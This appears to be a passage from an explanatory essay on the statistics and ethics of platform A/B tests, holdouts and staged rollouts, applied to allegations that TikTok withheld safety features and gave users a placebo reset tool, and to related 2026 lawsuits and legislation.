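TikTok's description of the test as routine is plausible, because holdouts are common. Companies use them partly because the measured gains of launched changes usually add up to more than the changes deliver together.

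Suppose a company tests 1,000 changes in a year, and each test measures the effect on time spent with a standard error of 0.1%. Of these changes, 900 do nothing and 100 raise time spent by 0.2%. The company launches a change if its measured gain is more than 1.96 standard errors. About 2.5% of the useless changes pass by luck, and their average measured gain is

φ(1.96) / [1 − Φ(1.96)] = 0.0584 / 0.025 = 2.34 standard errors,

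where φ is the height of the normal curve and Φ is the area to its left. Each therefore looks like a gain of about 0.23%, although it does nothing. The useful changes also look better than they are, because the company launches them mostly when luck is on their side.

| Kind of change | Tested | Launched, on average | Sum of measured gains | Sum of true gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 900 | 22.5 | 5.3% | 0% |
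| True gain of 0.2% | 100 | 51.6 | 14.3% | 10.3% |
| All | 1,000 | 74.1 | 19.6% | 10.3% |

The launch reports show nearly twice the real improvement. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It matters less to a team that only has to pick the better of two versions than to one that reports the size of its improvements, a distinction that *Valuing Winners* (2026) draws.

*Winner's Curse* (Lee and Shen, 2018) studied the problem at the rental platform Airbnb. For a test with true effect θ, standard error σ and a threshold of c standard errors, the average overstatement is σ × φ(c − θ/σ). Adding this up over all 1,000 tests, including those the company rejected, gives the gap of about 9 points in the table. The true effects are unknown, so Lee and Shen use estimates instead and subtract the resulting bias from the total.

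Their method corrects the total but not the figure for any single change. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues at Meta correct each result by pulling it towards zero. A standard version multiplies every measured gain by τ/(τ + σ²), where τ is the average squared size of true effects, estimated from past experiments. In the example τ is 0.4σ², so every gain shrinks to 29% of its measured size and the total comes to 5.6%. That is too low, because the formula cuts large, real gains by the same proportion as lucky ones.

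Mudd and colleagues replace τ in that formula with (measured gain² + τ)/4, which grows with the measured gain. A gain of 2 standard errors then shrinks to 1.05, but a gain of 4 shrinks only to 3.2. The total in the example becomes 12.8%, much closer to the true 10.3%. They report that their method also outperformed existing ones in simulations and on Meta's experiments. It removes only the error due to luck, so a gain caused by interference would remain.

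A holdout can directly measure the total effect of launched changes. *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post by Statsig, which sells testing software, describes how most teams on Facebook's main app use one. They withhold new changes from 1% to 5% of users at the start of each half-year, compare everyone else with them at the end, then release the group and start a new one. Because the comparison uses fresh data, the luck that helped a change get launched does not inflate its result again. The comparison also accounts for changes that might work against one another.

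Missing six months of better thumbnails does little harm to people in a general holdout, but they also miss protective changes unless the company exempts those changes.

### Releasing a change in stages

Someone has to receive a new version first, and it may harm them. A staged rollout limits how many people are exposed. A typical procedure has four steps.

1. The team chooses guardrail metrics, which are measures that the change must not worsen, such as crashes, user reports or the share of harmful videos in feeds. It sets a limit for each.
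2. It releases the change to about 1% of users and picks a control group of the same size.
3. It compares the groups at planned times, and withdraws the change if a guardrail metric crosses its limit.
4. Otherwise it expands the release, perhaps to 10%, then 50%, then everyone.

The third step needs a stopping rule, because repeated checks make false alarms more likely. A team that checks a harmless change ten times at equal intervals, and stops whenever a difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, will stop by mistake about 19% of the time. Raising the threshold to about 2.56 at every check brings this back to 5%, but real harm then takes longer to detect. If the possible harm is serious, a team may reasonably accept more false alarms, since a false alarm only causes a delay.

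A more basic problem is that small stages contain too few cases of rare harms. Suppose a platform has 150 million users, 1 in 10,000 of them suffers a serious harm connected with its feed each year, and a new ranking raises that risk by a fifth. If each stage lasts a week, the team would see the following.

| Users on the new ranking | Expected cases in an equal control group | Expected cases under the new ranking | Average gap, in standard errors |
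|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.9 | 3.5 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 28.8 | 34.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 144 | 173 | 1.6 |

On average, no stage reaches the 1.96 threshold, yet the full launch would harm an extra 3,000 people a year. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the team would need nearly three years with 1% of users in each group, or about 15 weeks with 10%. A week without a guardrail alert is therefore poor evidence of safety. Under a stricter rule, the company would expand the release only once the data rule out an increase above an agreed size, but for rare harms this would take a long time.

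Companies instead count common events that they believe lead to the rare ones, such as views of self-harm videos. These counts are precise within days, but they are surrogates and may not track the harm.

Some harms also appear only when a policy reaches many people, as with the page that switched to provocative posts once a quarter of its followers were on the new ranking. Rollout stages of 1% and 10% would both have passed every guardrail because the harmful posts did not exist yet.

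### Why switching back may not undo the damage

Engineers can restore an old ranking rule in minutes, but the users, the creators and the recommender have all changed in the meantime.

The recommender's part is the easiest to calculate. Suppose it trains on the last 90 days of logs, and a faulty ranking ran for 30 days. On the day of the rollback, a third of the training data comes from the faulty period. The share stays at a third for another 60 days, while older logs leave the window, and reaches zero after 90. Engineers can remove the faulty data sooner by deleting that month's logs or reloading a saved model, but the system then loses what it had learned about that month's videos. Each user's viewing history still contains videos the faulty ranking showed, and erasing that history would also remove evidence of tastes the user wants the feed to reflect.

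A platform cannot restore its users to an earlier state. The bedtime clips still affected late-night use weeks after they stopped, whether because the model kept what it had learned or because people kept the habit. Creators who have adapted to a ranking also need time to notice that it is gone.

Ending a holdout raises the same difficulty. When TikTok moved its control users to the safer version, their histories still reflected months of the old feed, which may have weakened the protection at first.

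### When is withholding protection defensible?

Platforms have reason to measure the effects of protective changes because those changes can fail. The bedtime clips raised late-night use, and the platform learned this only because it had a control group. A filter on sad videos might remove some that comfort people, or lead them to search for more harmful ones. Even strong critics of TikTok accept part of this argument. In a letter released by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal call the decision to withhold the protections "depraved", but also write that "testing for effectiveness is common practice".

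Medical researchers justify withholding a treatment by equipoise, genuine uncertainty about which arm of a trial is better for the participants. According to the document, TikTok wanted to measure the change's effect on use. *A TikTok A/B Test Proves It Is Responsible for What Users See*, a commentary on the Bloomberg story, points out that Google tries new features on a small group first, and takes TikTok's 90/10 split as a sign that the company already expected the change to be an improvement. Even so, TikTok could not be certain of the benefit, but that uncertainty does not seem to have been the main reason for the test.

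Measuring the commercial cost of a safety change can still help users. A company that finds the cost is small has less reason to weaken the change later. An early cost can also turn into a gain, as it did when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, so a long holdout may keep a company from rejecting a good change too early.

Whether the test was justified depends on what TikTok would have done with a bad result. If it would have kept the safer feed whatever happened to daily users, the test had little benefit to weigh against the risk. If a large enough loss of users would have led it to withdraw the change, it was willing to trade safety for engagement, as the senators allege. TikTok could reply that a bad result might have led it to narrow the filter rather than drop it. The senators asked whether it had ever abandoned or altered a safety feature because of its effect on engagement.

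The winner's curse is of little help to TikTok here. It inflates the results of changes that a company launches because they scored well, but TikTok presumably launched this one for safety. An estimate made before the launch would not have had that bias.

Even someone who accepts the test's purpose can object to its scale. A former leader of a TikTok trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the control group was too large and that the test should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos. According to The Next Web, the 2023 document recommended a control group below 1% and a test of seven days. That would still have left at least 1.8 million people without the change, but the total exposure in user-days would have been more than 400 times smaller than with 15 million people for a year.

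The test would have lost little precision with the smaller group. If half of 150 million users open the app on a given day, holding back 10% of users gives the company an 80% chance of detecting a 0.08% change in the number of users that day. Holding back 1% gives it the same chance of detecting a 0.23% change. That is enough to reveal any large commercial cost, although a week is too short to show how the cost develops.

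Neither design is good at showing whether the safer feed prevents serious harm, which is the most important question. The smaller test would include too few cases. The larger one might include enough, but only by leaving millions of people, including children, exposed to the risk until enough cases accumulated. Large medical trials involve the same conflict, and often have an independent committee that sees the results early and can stop the trial.

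A platform could also protect individuals during a test by moving any control user to the safer version once harmful videos exceeded a set share of that user's feed. Random assignment would remain valid if the platform still counted those users in the control group's average. The measured effect would shrink if the change mostly affected those users, but underestimating the loss in engagement is a minor drawback. Leaving out minors would be simpler, but the platform would learn nothing about the group that regulators worry about most.

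### A reset button that did nothing

New York also alleges that TikTok gave some users a fake version of Algo Refresh, a safety tool meant to reset their recommendations. Jones (2026) reports in *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* that, according to the state, in 2023 the company repeatedly gave thousands of users, including teenagers and children, a version that did nothing, while they believed it had reset their feeds. TikTok allegedly compared them with users who had the working tool to study time on the app and advertising revenue. The state also says the working version changed recommendations only temporarily. TikTok has broadly denied New York's allegations.

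People who press a reset button differ from people who do not, and pressing it may change how they watch even if the feed stays the same. A placebo group separates these influences from the effect of the reset. But unlike patients in a placebo trial, who agree that they may receive a dummy pill, these users had not agreed to a placebo. A product manager reportedly objected at the time that the feature was "about algorithm transparency and control" and that a placebo group "completely conflicts with that".

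The company could instead have offered the tool to a random half of users first and compared the two halves, as Australia could do with its chronological feed. Users without the tool would have known that they did not have it.

### The law in 2026

US rules on research with human subjects mainly cover studies that the federal government funds or conducts, so a company testing its own product usually needs no approval from an ethics board. The legal pressure on TikTok comes from other sources.

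New York sued TikTok in 2024 over harm to young users. In May 2025 a judge let the fraud and deception claims proceed but struck some allegations (Mealey's, *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit*, 2025). The state added the claims about experiments in August 2026, and a judge unsealed them in October. The state argues that TikTok told the public that safety came first while giving some users "an experience that TikTok has made less safe by design". On that theory, the problem is that the tests contradicted the company's promises, so disclosure might matter as much as the tests' design. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

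Chase Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2025 under Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and the parents have appealed. A backtest complicates that defence because it shifts the dispute from what users posted to which algorithm the company assigned to an account.

Settlements may change practice before court rulings do. In September 2026 TikTok agreed to pay Alabama up to $300 million and to change how the app works for the state's teenagers. Meta reached an agreement worth up to $18 billion with nearly every state, and Claims Journal reports that $5.3 billion of it depends on whether TikTok and Snap make similar commitments.

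Congress is divided over whether to require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental-health harms to minors. The Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn and Blumenthal wrote, would impose this duty. A Senate committee approved it on 5 August 2026, the day after Bloomberg's story. The House had passed its own bill in June without the duty because of concerns about free speech. Carville reports that Blackburn thinks the duty would help prevent such experiments. It is less clear how the duty would apply to a small, short test of an unproven safety feature, since reasonable care might require the company to find out whether the feature works.

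The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess every year the risks of their systems, and to do so before they release features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Bloomberg Law's *TikTok Hit By EU Ultimatum Over Addictive Design Dangers* (2026) reports that EU regulators reached a preliminary view in February 2026 that TikTok's design may break the law.

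Results from tests of safety features would be natural evidence for these assessments. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's assessments with documents from US lawsuits and found that the companies' detailed data on harm to minors was largely missing from them. Meta, for example, had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use its optional tools for taking a break.
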